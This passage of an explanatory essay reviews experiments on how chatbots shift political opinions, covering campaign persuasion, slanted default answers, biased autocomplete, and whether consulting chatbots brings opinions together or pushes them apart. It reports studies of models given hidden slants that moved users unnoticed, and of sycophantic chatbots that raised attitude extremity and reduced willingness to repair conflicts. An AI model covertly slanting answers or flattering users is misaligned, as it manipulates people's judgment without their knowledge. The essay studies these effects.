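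The "upper limit" applies only to a single conversation, but people may consult a chatbot for years. If each monthly conversation added 4 points and 40% of the accumulated effect remained a month later, the total just after a conversation would level off at about 6.7 points. This calculation assumes every conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful once people have heard the main arguments.

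A chatbot's persuasive effect also depends on who uses it. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports larger effects among people who trust AI and smaller ones among people who are politically involved. People who get news from chatbots tend to trust them more and to be more partisan, so it's unclear whether they are easier or harder to persuade than other people.

### Is exposure the bottleneck?

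Sceptics argue that persuasiveness matters little if few people have these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call this a critical bottleneck. The long, fact-filled conversations that changed opinions most require attention, and many people have little interest in politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* similarly predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits of exposure. On this view, people who avoid political news will also avoid political chatbots.

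The chatbots had the largest effects on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, but a Trump supporter has little reason to open a chatbot run by the Harris campaign. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that getting such voters to take part would be a major challenge. A campaign would probably attract its own supporters, whose preferences can shift less in its favor, although it might persuade a few more of them to vote.

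Campaigns may not need to lure people to chatbots, because people already choose to use them. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tariff wants an answer and will probably read it. In the British experiments, participants had to send only two messages to be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns on average, which suggests that people can find them engaging. However, people who sign up for online studies may enjoy this sort of task more than most.

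The reply is reasonable, but it does not justify applying the experimental effects to all chatbot users. Most people use chatbots for things other than politics, and few Americans said they were asking them about the 2026 election. Those who do ask usually talk to a general-purpose product that has not been instructed to persuade them. The experiments combined that instruction with a captive audience. A campaign can instruct a chatbot to persuade but struggles to get people to talk to it. An AI company already has the users, though it would have to add the instruction.

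A chatbot instructed to persuade could bring up politics without being asked. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that suggests a dish for dinner and adds that it is Kamala Harris's favourite. Such a remark would reach people who avoid political news, but it lacks the detailed evidence that made chatbots persuasive in the experiments.

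### The arithmetic of scale

The shift in a population's average opinion equals the effect of a conversation multiplied by the share of people who have one and the share of the effect that lasts. If a conversation with a campaign's chatbot moves people 4 points, 5% of voters have one, and half of the effect lasts until the election, the average moves by 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. The assumptions about reach and all the figures in the last row are invented.

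| Scenario | Effect on people reached | Share reached | Share of effect that lasts | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign's chatbot | 4 points | 5% | 50% | 0.10 |
| The same chatbot, with the fading seen in the US | 4 points | 5% | 26% | 0.05 |
| The most persuasive chatbot in the British estimate | 15.9 points | 5% | 40% | 0.32 |
| A slightly slanted default answer | 1 point | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

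The 4-point figure is a high estimate for a US presidential election because it comes from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate and discussed policy. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. But an advertisement can reach millions of people who never asked to see it, so advertising may have a larger total effect even if it is less persuasive.

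A small average shift can still matter in a close race. In a state with 5 million voters, a chatbot that reached 5% of them would talk to 250,000 people. If it raised the share voting for its candidate by 2.1 percentage points, as the pro-Harris chatbot did, and half of that increase lasted, the candidate would gain about 2,600 votes. This assumes that people vote as they told the researchers they would.

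Even this gain could disappear if the other side did the same. Suppose two campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and each reaches a random 5% of voters. If one moves the average up by 0.1 points and the other moves it down by 0.1, the average doesn't change, although some individuals have changed their minds. The small Llama model's improvement makes evenly matched campaigns more likely, since a campaign without access to the best commercial models could still build a strongly persuasive chatbot. The gains would not cancel out if one side reached more people or had a better training method that it kept secret.

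Unlike a campaign chatbot, a shared default answer faces no opposing campaign. If a popular chatbot slightly favours one side of a dispute, it pushes all its users in the same direction, and rival chatbots add to the push if they lean the same way. In the table, a default that moves people by only 1 point has more than twice the effect of the 4-point campaign chatbot, because it reaches ten times as many people. Newspapers, relatives and politicians may still push back, and a default that gives both sides equal weight may not push anyone. The 1-point effect is an assumption, since the experiments in Britain, North America and Poland all measured chatbots that were trying to persuade.

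## Do ordinary chatbot answers move opinions without trying to?

The last row of the previous section's table is based on a guess that a slightly slanted default answer moves its readers by 1 point out of 100. Researchers have started to measure this effect by giving people answers from models that nobody had told to persuade. Two experiments found small shifts and a third found none. Experiments in which researchers secretly gave a model a slant found larger effects, but they are much better evidence of what a company could do than of what current products do.

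### Four versions of the same history

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was the 1968 protests by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front, who wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of color.

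The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions of both accounts. One version came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a "historian and teacher". For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so they differed in framing.

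After each account, people answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. Their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged across the two events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
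| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |

The default summary therefore had about half the effect of one the researchers deliberately made liberal. All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant.

The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, so average opinion shifted without the groups moving closer together. The conservative version significantly moved only conservatives, by 0.17 points to the right, which would push liberals and conservatives slightly further apart.

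The default version had no significant effect on any of the three groups when they were analysed separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but another statistical test moderately favoured no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect on everyone combined. If about 480 people read each version, the 95% confidence interval for the default effect is roughly 0.01 to 0.19 points, so the true effect could be much smaller than 0.1.

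Two events are also a narrow basis for a claim about chatbots. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of other events too, including protests against unions and race riots against Black Americans, even without the instruction to act as a historian. But no one measured how those summaries affected readers.

### Is Wikipedia a neutral baseline?

The experiment doesn't show that Wikipedia's accounts are neutral. If they leaned slightly to the right, a balanced summary would have produced the same result. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia moved people away from what they already thought.

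Wikipedia is a better baseline for a different question, which is what changes when people ask a chatbot instead of looking things up in an encyclopedia. Answering that doesn't require knowing which source is neutral, but it does require knowing what people would otherwise have read. Some people who ask a chatbot about a strike in 1919 would probably have read nothing.

Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that another difference is that Wikipedia emphasizes transparency about how its entries are edited, while the development of chatbots is opaque. Readers who suspect a slant in a Wikipedia article can look up who wrote the sentence and dispute it, whereas chatbot users can only ask the chatbot again.

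### Conversations with models nobody had slanted

Shu's participants read a fixed text. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 695 registered US voters exchanged five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The researchers did not ask the models to favour either man. Another 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts on political questions.

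People divided 100% between Biden and Trump before and after they either talked to a model or only wrote. Among those who talked to a model, the average share for Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. The effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points compared with people who only wrote, depending on the model. The average share for Biden rose from 8.1% to 10.6% among Trump supporters and from 50% to 54.2% among neutral voters, but stayed at 93.1% among Biden supporters.

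It isn't clear that the models' slant caused this. All three models spoke more favourably of Biden, but GPT-4 Turbo, which favoured him least, had the largest effect compared with the people who only wrote. Some Trump supporters said they had moved because the model seemed fair. Others reacted against an obvious slant and ended up supporting Trump more strongly. The figures for Trump supporters alone also need some caution, because people who first answer near one end of a scale tend to answer closer to the middle the next time, whatever happens in between.

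*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against an effect. The researchers asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, most participants discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes. The researchers used the most liberal and most conservative models they could find on each topic. They told some models to argue for one side, and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

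The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on opinions. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, a very slight shift away from the model's side. Telling the same models to argue for a side added 10.6 points. The main test compared liberal models with conservative ones, so it could not detect an effect that all the models shared. But neither kind had a detectable effect when the researchers compared it with no conversation or a balanced one.

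Aldahoul and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was a 25% change in the odds of supporting a proposal, which would move an evenly split public to about 56% support. Their data ruled out an effect that large. The default effect in Shu's experiment, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, would move an evenly split public by about the same amount. So on these four topics the effect is probably smaller than Shu's central estimate, though it could still lie in the lower half of Shu's range.

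The topics may explain some of the difference. Most Americans already have a view on gun control, but few have one on the Seattle General Strike. Asking only whether people support or oppose a proposal is also a crude measure, since they can come to like it more without changing sides.

Another possibility is that the models in the conversations weren't very slanted. The researchers chose them for how they answered survey questions while playing an American voter, and Timoneda's audit showed that many systems decline to take a side when a user asks them directly. Aldahoul and colleagues also collected 883 political questions that real users had put to ChatGPT, and had a panel of three models judge the answers. The panel rated 81% of ChatGPT's original answers as neutral, and between 64% and 80% of the answers from five newer models. The three models' ratings often differed, so these percentages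 are rough. If most everyday answers are close to neutral, users aren't exposed to much slant.

### Models with a hidden slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, secretly instructed GPT-3.5 to be liberal or conservative, or left it neutral. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and asked them to discuss obscure subjects with the model, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. People used the chatbot much like a search engine, and about four fifths began by asking it to explain the subject.

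Participants then played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and the chatbot commented on their first attempt. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's share by 6.6 points.

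The slanted models used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but differed in framing. The conservative model wrote about "the safety of our citizens", and the liberal one about "investing in education and welfare for a more equitable society". Neither phrase contains a false claim, but each emphasizes a different reason for spending money.

These results don't show how GPT-3.5 affects people by default, because the researchers added the slant. The neutral version is better evidence of that. On the two subjects that liberals usually favour, it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. Fisher and colleagues suspect that people had no party line to follow on such obscure subjects. This fits the pattern of larger effects on unfamiliar questions, but a factual description of a law that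 protects wildlife may make people like it even without any slant.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

People also use AI to write, and many email programs and word processors now suggest the next words as a person types. These suggestions could influence the writer as well as the reader.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to test this on a public issue, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3. Hidden instructions made these suggestions either favourable or hostile to social media.

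People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The hostile assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% in full from the assistant, so laziness alone doesn't explain the effect.

Their opinions also differed in a later survey. After using the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the hostile one by 0.19. But the researchers hadn't asked for people's opinions beforehand, fearing that people would then stick to them.

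A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, filled this gap with two experiments involving 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those who saw AI suggestions in favour of it ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

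In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. People who saw the suggestions moved from those opinions towards the AI's position, and people who wrote unaided did not.

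### Do people adopt the views they write?

The researchers' main explanation is that writing something can lead a person to believe it. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen. People without a firm view may work out what they think from what they have just written (self-perception theory). People may also change their opinion to match what they wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). Or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily when someone asks for their opinion (biased scanning).

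Alternatively, the suggestions may simply have taught people new arguments. The first of the 2026 experiments tested this by showing some participants a list of the AI's arguments before they wrote. The list had less effect than the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues also found that people's posts were slanted from the first sentence, whereas a writer persuaded by good arguments would probably have shifted gradually.

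However, about 30% of participants in the 2026 study's first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions moved too. These people can't have come to believe the AI's sentences by writing them. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from the AI's position. That makes their shift harder to dismiss. Biased scanning seems to explain their shift best, because it requires only that people think about an argument. They may also have written replies to the suggestions in their own words.

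This means a person who reads a chatbot's answer about standardized testing is in roughly the same position as someone who saw the list. A person who has a chatbot help draft a letter to a school board is closer to someone who saw the suggestions, and may be more open to influence. The size of the effect in real products is unknown because the experimenters deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant. In Jakesch's experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Commercial models also slant the posts they edit, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found, but less blatantly.

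### Noticing the slant

People often miss a slant, especially one they agree with. In Jakesch's experiment, only 10% of participants whose views matched the assistant's slant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. In the 2026 study, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Fisher's participants did better, perhaps because they could question the chatbot, but only 54% of those with a slanted model recognized the slant.

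Knowing that an AI is biased may not protect people much from its influence. Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed the slant changed their views about as much as those who didn't, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. In the second of the 2026 autocomplete experiments, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

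Warnings have worked better in conversations. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when people first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. A vaguer message about a bias that AI companies try to correct reduced persuasion significantly less. The people who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

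*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also tested warnings before conversations with a persuasive model and found that they helped. Autocomplete may be different because a wary person in a conversation can challenge a claim before accepting it, while an autocomplete suggestion arrives when the writer is still working out what to say. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each suggestion.

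The result on party bias bears on whether chatbots bring the two parties' views closer together. Politicians such as Vance already tell their supporters that chatbots are biased against them, and among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe this about their own side. If one party's supporters discount the default answer and the other's don't, the same answer will move them by different amounts. When the answer lies between the two parties' positions, the gap would narrow less than if both sides trusted the answer equally. When the answer favors the party that trusts it, the other party's distrust could help keep them apart.

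### How large are these effects?

| Source | What people used | Compared with | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Default summaries | Wikipedia | 0.10 on a five-point scale |
| Potter and colleagues | Unslanted instructions, candidates | Writing alone | 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100 |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Unslanted instructions, policies | Models of the opposite lean | None detected |
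| Jakesch and colleagues | Slanted suggestions | Writing alone | 0.19 to 0.22 standard deviations |
| Dolan, on the 2026 study | Slanted suggestions | Writing alone | Almost 0.5 on a five-point scale |

The default effect in Shu's experiment, 0.1 points on a five-point scale, is too small to detect in any one person. Someone who answers the same survey question twice will often choose a neighbouring option the second time, which changes the answer by a full point. The average would shift by 0.1 if one reader in ten chose an answer one step more liberal and the rest didn't change. If we picked one reader of the default summary and one reader of Wikipedia at random, the first would be the more liberal of the two only about 54% of the time.

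Random noise affects all the groups in an experiment and largely averages out when they are big, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the effect. But it makes small effects uncertain, which is why the true effect in Shu's study could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Another problem is that people gave their opinions just after reading. Someone who has just spent a few minutes reading about strikers' grievances may have them in mind when asked about strikes, but not a week later.

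Small effects are normal in this field. Aldahoul and colleagues cite a study in which campaign advertisements changed candidates' ratings by an average of 0.05 on a five-point scale. By comparison, a change of 0.1 is not small for a summary that no one wrote to persuade, although opinions of a candidate are probably harder to change than opinions related to a forgotten strike.

### Do small effects add up?

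Karell calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" if someone often uses chatbots for factual information. Much of the concern about default answers depends on whether effects compound, but none of these experiments tested that, since each measured opinions after one short session or a few tasks in a single sitting. Dolan reports that the effect of repeated exposure to slanted suggestions is unknown, and Aldahoul and colleagues call compounding an open question.

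Most studies that follow people for longer haven't tested whether ordinary answers change opinions. *Tailored to you* (2026) tracked people over repeated chatbot sessions and found that they came to see the chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it. This could make later answers more persuasive, but the reported changes are in how people saw the chatbot, not in their political opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation with a chatbot that defied people's expectations of a party reduced polarization, but the effect had gone by the follow-up. The researchers expect a lasting change to take repeated conversations, which they haven't tried.

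Adding up the effects of single answers can't settle the question either. If a default answer moves a reader by 0.1 points and the effect fades as fast as in the previous section's example of monthly conversations, one answer a month adds up to about 0.17 points and one a day to 3.3 points. The daily total is absurd, since it covers most of the distance from extremely conservative to extremely liberal. Later answers on a subject must therefore add less than the first, but no one has measured how much less.

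Compounding also requires answers that lean the same way each time. GPT-4o's summaries of labour and racial conflicts seem to do this. But a person who asks about a strike, a tax and a war may get a small push on each, and these would add up only if opinions on one subject affect opinions on the others.

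## Do people's opinions grow closer after they consult a chatbot?

Most experiments on chatbots and opinion report the average shift, from which we can't tell whether people ended up closer together. A few researchers have also measured how far apart people were, and their results conflict. Ordinary chatbots brought people's decisions closer together in one experiment, had no detectable effect on political attitudes in another, and may have slightly increased the spread of opinion on policy in a third.

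### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these polls' results as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people.

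The researchers took 65 proposals on twelve topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six topics were political, such as taxes, benefits, fossil fuels and voting rules. The other six were about chatbots, for example whether they should seem human. 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot, and rated them again. Three quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, while the rest, the control group, talked about travel.

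Each person talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. In the policy conversations, the researchers gave the models no instructions except to keep their name and maker secret, so the results reflect something close to the models' default behaviour. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This held for both the political topics and the topics about chatbots, but not for people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues see this pattern as a sign that the chatbots' influence was broadly desirable, since people in a deliberative poll change their minds after hearing reasons from several sides.

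The six models also had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities. If rival chatbots move people in the same direction, using different ones does little to preserve disagreement. However, each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between models.

The similarity to deliberative polls ended when the researchers looked at how far apart people were.

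| Change on the 0 to 10 scale | After talking to a chatbot | After a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | +0.11 (political topics), +0.10 (topics about chatbots) | −0.13 |
| Partisan gap | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The rise in the standard deviation of people's opinions from before to after the conversation was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (*p* = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that talking about policy with a chatbot makes people's opinions diverge.

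It is much better evidence against a large convergence. Suppose the standard deviation on a typical proposal was 3 points. If the chatbot's reply counted for 20% of each person's new opinion, as Burn-Murdoch assumed, and everyone got the same reply, the standard deviation would have fallen by 0.6 points. Even a weight of 5% would have lowered it by 0.15 points.

The change in the partisan gap was indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the reported *p*-value puts the true change between about −0.1 and +0.2, so a fall as large as the one in the deliberative polls is unlikely. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so some caution is warranted.

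### How the spread can rise while averages shift

Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy might explain the difference from deliberative polls, because a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to agree with a user. The suggested opening message may have contributed, since it asked the chatbot to be a "discussion partner" while the user explored their own views, which encouraged it to help people develop what they already think.

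Another possible explanation doesn't require sycophancy. The formula used so far assumes that everyone moves the same fraction *k* of the way to the chatbot's position. If people also differ in how they react, for reasons unrelated to their starting opinion, then

*σ′*² = (1 − *k*)²*σ*² + *τ*²,

where *σ* is the old standard deviation, *σ′* the new one, and *τ* the standard deviation of these individual reactions. Suppose *σ* is 3 and *k* is 0.05. The pull towards a common position would by itself reduce the spread to 2.85. But if *τ* is 1.2, the new spread is 3.09, slightly more than before. One person might take a discussion of wind power as a reason to worry about the electricity grid, and another as a reason to build faster.

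These numbers are invented but plausible. Participants' ratings of the political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points, up or down. Some of that movement occurs because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice.

Other researchers could test the two explanations using the data that Hewitt and colleagues have published. If sycophancy is responsible, people who initially supported a proposal should have become more supportive and opponents more opposed, compared with similar people in the control group. If people simply reacted differently, the two sides should not have moved apart in this way.

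### Decisions moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested decisions instead of policy opinions and found that people's decisions became more similar when they consulted a chatbot. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten of thirty tasks, most with real money at stake. In one, people chose how much of their $3 to send to a stranger. In others, they divided money between savings and an investment fund or worked out a tax bill. In the task closest to an opinion poll, they said how much they supported a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

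After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The ordinary version of the chatbot mimicked the style of products like ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann measure polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who lean in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22 standard deviations, and both groups moved about equally far towards each other. The estimated gap fell in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the fall was at least marginally significant in only ten.

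The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. For the version they deliberately made more sycophantic, the share was 77%, and the opinion gap fell by a statistically insignificant 0.03. Sycophancy therefore did work against convergence, but even the more sycophantic version didn't push people apart.

Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Most had correctly expected it to be sycophantic, so their mistake was about how people would respond.

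Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people had often overlooked the reasons against their first inclination. Someone who wants to keep the $3 has probably already thought of the main reason to keep it. If a chatbot gives that reason and another for keeping the money, but also one for sharing it, the reason to share may be the only one that affects the person's decision. An answer that favors one side can therefore still bring people closer together, as long as it includes a reason for the other side.

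Two other results fit this explanation. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer, and they felt more certain of their decisions, including on tasks that depended on their own preferences. Extra time to think can't explain the convergence by itself, because talking to the more sycophantic chatbot took time too.

The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. Opinions converged more among participants who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. This suggests the result is not limited to people for whom chatbots are a novelty, although all of these decisions were made in an experiment.

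### Gun control, abortion and immigration

People can learn something from a four-minute conversation about a $3 sharing game they have never played, but they have usually already heard much more about gun control. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people that tested whether chatbots affect opinions on such issues.

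In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version that validated their views and some with a version that challenged them. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

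The ordinary models had no significant effect on how extreme people's attitudes were. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the researchers had expected GPT-4o to make attitudes more extreme. It also reports that the validating chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the challenging one reduced extremity by 2.28. The researchers had recruited similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so more extreme attitudes would probably mean a larger spread of opinion.

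In the third experiment, some chatbots used facts to validate or challenge people, and others did so without facts. The validating and challenging chatbots differed in their effect on how extreme people's views were only when they used facts. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect better than flattery or agreement did.

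Both results suggest that omitting facts keeps people's opinions apart more than flattery does. This makes Fu and colleagues' finding more worrying, because the models they audited left out one side's facts or arguments much more often when they had information about a user's politics. A company could make its chatbot less flattering without fixing these omissions.

Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and considered the sycophantic ones unbiased. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings are compatible if people like about as much agreement as chatbots already provide. Companies would then have little reason to make their chatbots more sycophantic or to make them challenge users.

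Sycophancy may do more harm in personal quarrels, where a chatbot gets only one side of the story. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI also made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. If both people in a quarrel consulted such a chatbot, they could end up further apart. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, this research compared a sycophantic AI with a less agreeable one, so it doesn't show what people would have done without AI.

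### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Subject | Measure | Effect of an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Policy proposals | Standard deviation | Up about 0.1 on a 0 to 10 scale, not significantly different from the control group |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Policy proposals | Partisan gap | No significant change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Thirty kinds of decision | Gap between people leaning opposite ways | Down 0.22 standard deviations |
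| Rathje and colleagues | Partisan political issues | Extremity of attitudes | No significant change |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. If half of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants leaned each way, a gap of 1.03 standard deviations between the two groups would account for only about a quarter of the overall variance, since (1.03/2)² is about 0.27. The rest would come from disagreement among people who leaned the same way.

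If a chatbot cut the gap by 0.22 and didn't affect disagreement within each group, the overall standard deviation would fall by only about 5%. If disagreement within each group also grew by 6% or 7%, it wouldn't fall at all. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that their measure and the overall spread can move in opposite directions when most people lean the same way. Their result therefore shows that people moved away from their first inclinations, but not that everyone's choices became more alike.

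The topic also matters. On a familiar issue such as abortion, a chatbot can offer fewer reasons that people haven't already considered, and party loyalty gives people a motive to resist them. But topic can't fully explain the results. Half of Hewitt and colleagues' topics were about how chatbots should behave, an issue on which few people have a party line to follow. The spread of opinion increased about as much on these topics as on the political ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

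The conversations also had different aims. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked about a single decision they were about to make, while Hewitt and colleagues' participants talked about a whole topic and then rated three to eight proposals, some of which the chatbot may never have discussed. For example, a conversation about ranked-choice voting in general may not include an argument about using it in state elections.

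People with moderate views may also react differently from people with extreme views. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. The transcripts suggested that moderates were more easily convinced, while people with more extreme views could become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This finding was exploratory, and it may not apply to ordinary chatbots because the ones in the study were instructed to persuade.

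If it does apply, the spread of opinion could grow even while most people moved towards a chatbot's position. For example, the five people from the first section have opinions of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If they consult a chatbot whose position is 60, and the three in the middle each move a tenth of the way towards it, those three end up at 33, 51 and 69. If the other two react against the chatbot and move to 8 and 92, the standard deviation of the five opinions rises from 28.3 to 28.9.

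### When everyone hears the same verdict

In all these experiments, the chatbot could adapt to the user. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) instead tested what happens when an AI gives everyone the same answer to a moral question. They asked 165 people in Russia to judge 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Before answering, some participants heard four people on a video call give the same answer. Others heard what they believed was an autonomous AI but was actually a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. A control group heard neither.

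In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against common moral norms. When the supposed AI gave only its answer, participants conformed to it less than to the people on the call. When it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, it influenced participants about as much as the human majority did. This fits the evidence from the persuasion experiments that people respond to a chatbot's arguments and not just to its answer.

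However, participants had to answer aloud immediately after the AI, and the researchers didn't test whether their views lasted. Some may have gone along with an answer they would have rejected in private. Ordinary chatbots also usually avoid one-sided verdicts on disputed moral questions, as Timoneda's audit of answers on abortion showed.

Even when a chatbot really does change people's answers, it doesn't necessarily make them more alike. Suppose 90 out of 100 people would choose the same answer to a dilemma, and a chatbot persuades 30 of those 90 to choose the other, leaving the group split 60 to 40. A chatbot makes answers more uniform if it sides with the majority, or if it persuades enough people to create a larger majority for the other answer. If it defends an unpopular view with only moderate success, people end up more divided.

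### Political discussion on Reddit after ChatGPT's launch

Experiments can isolate the effect of a conversation, but they can't show what happens when people use chatbots in their own way. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people in r/politics, the largest political forum on the discussion site Reddit.

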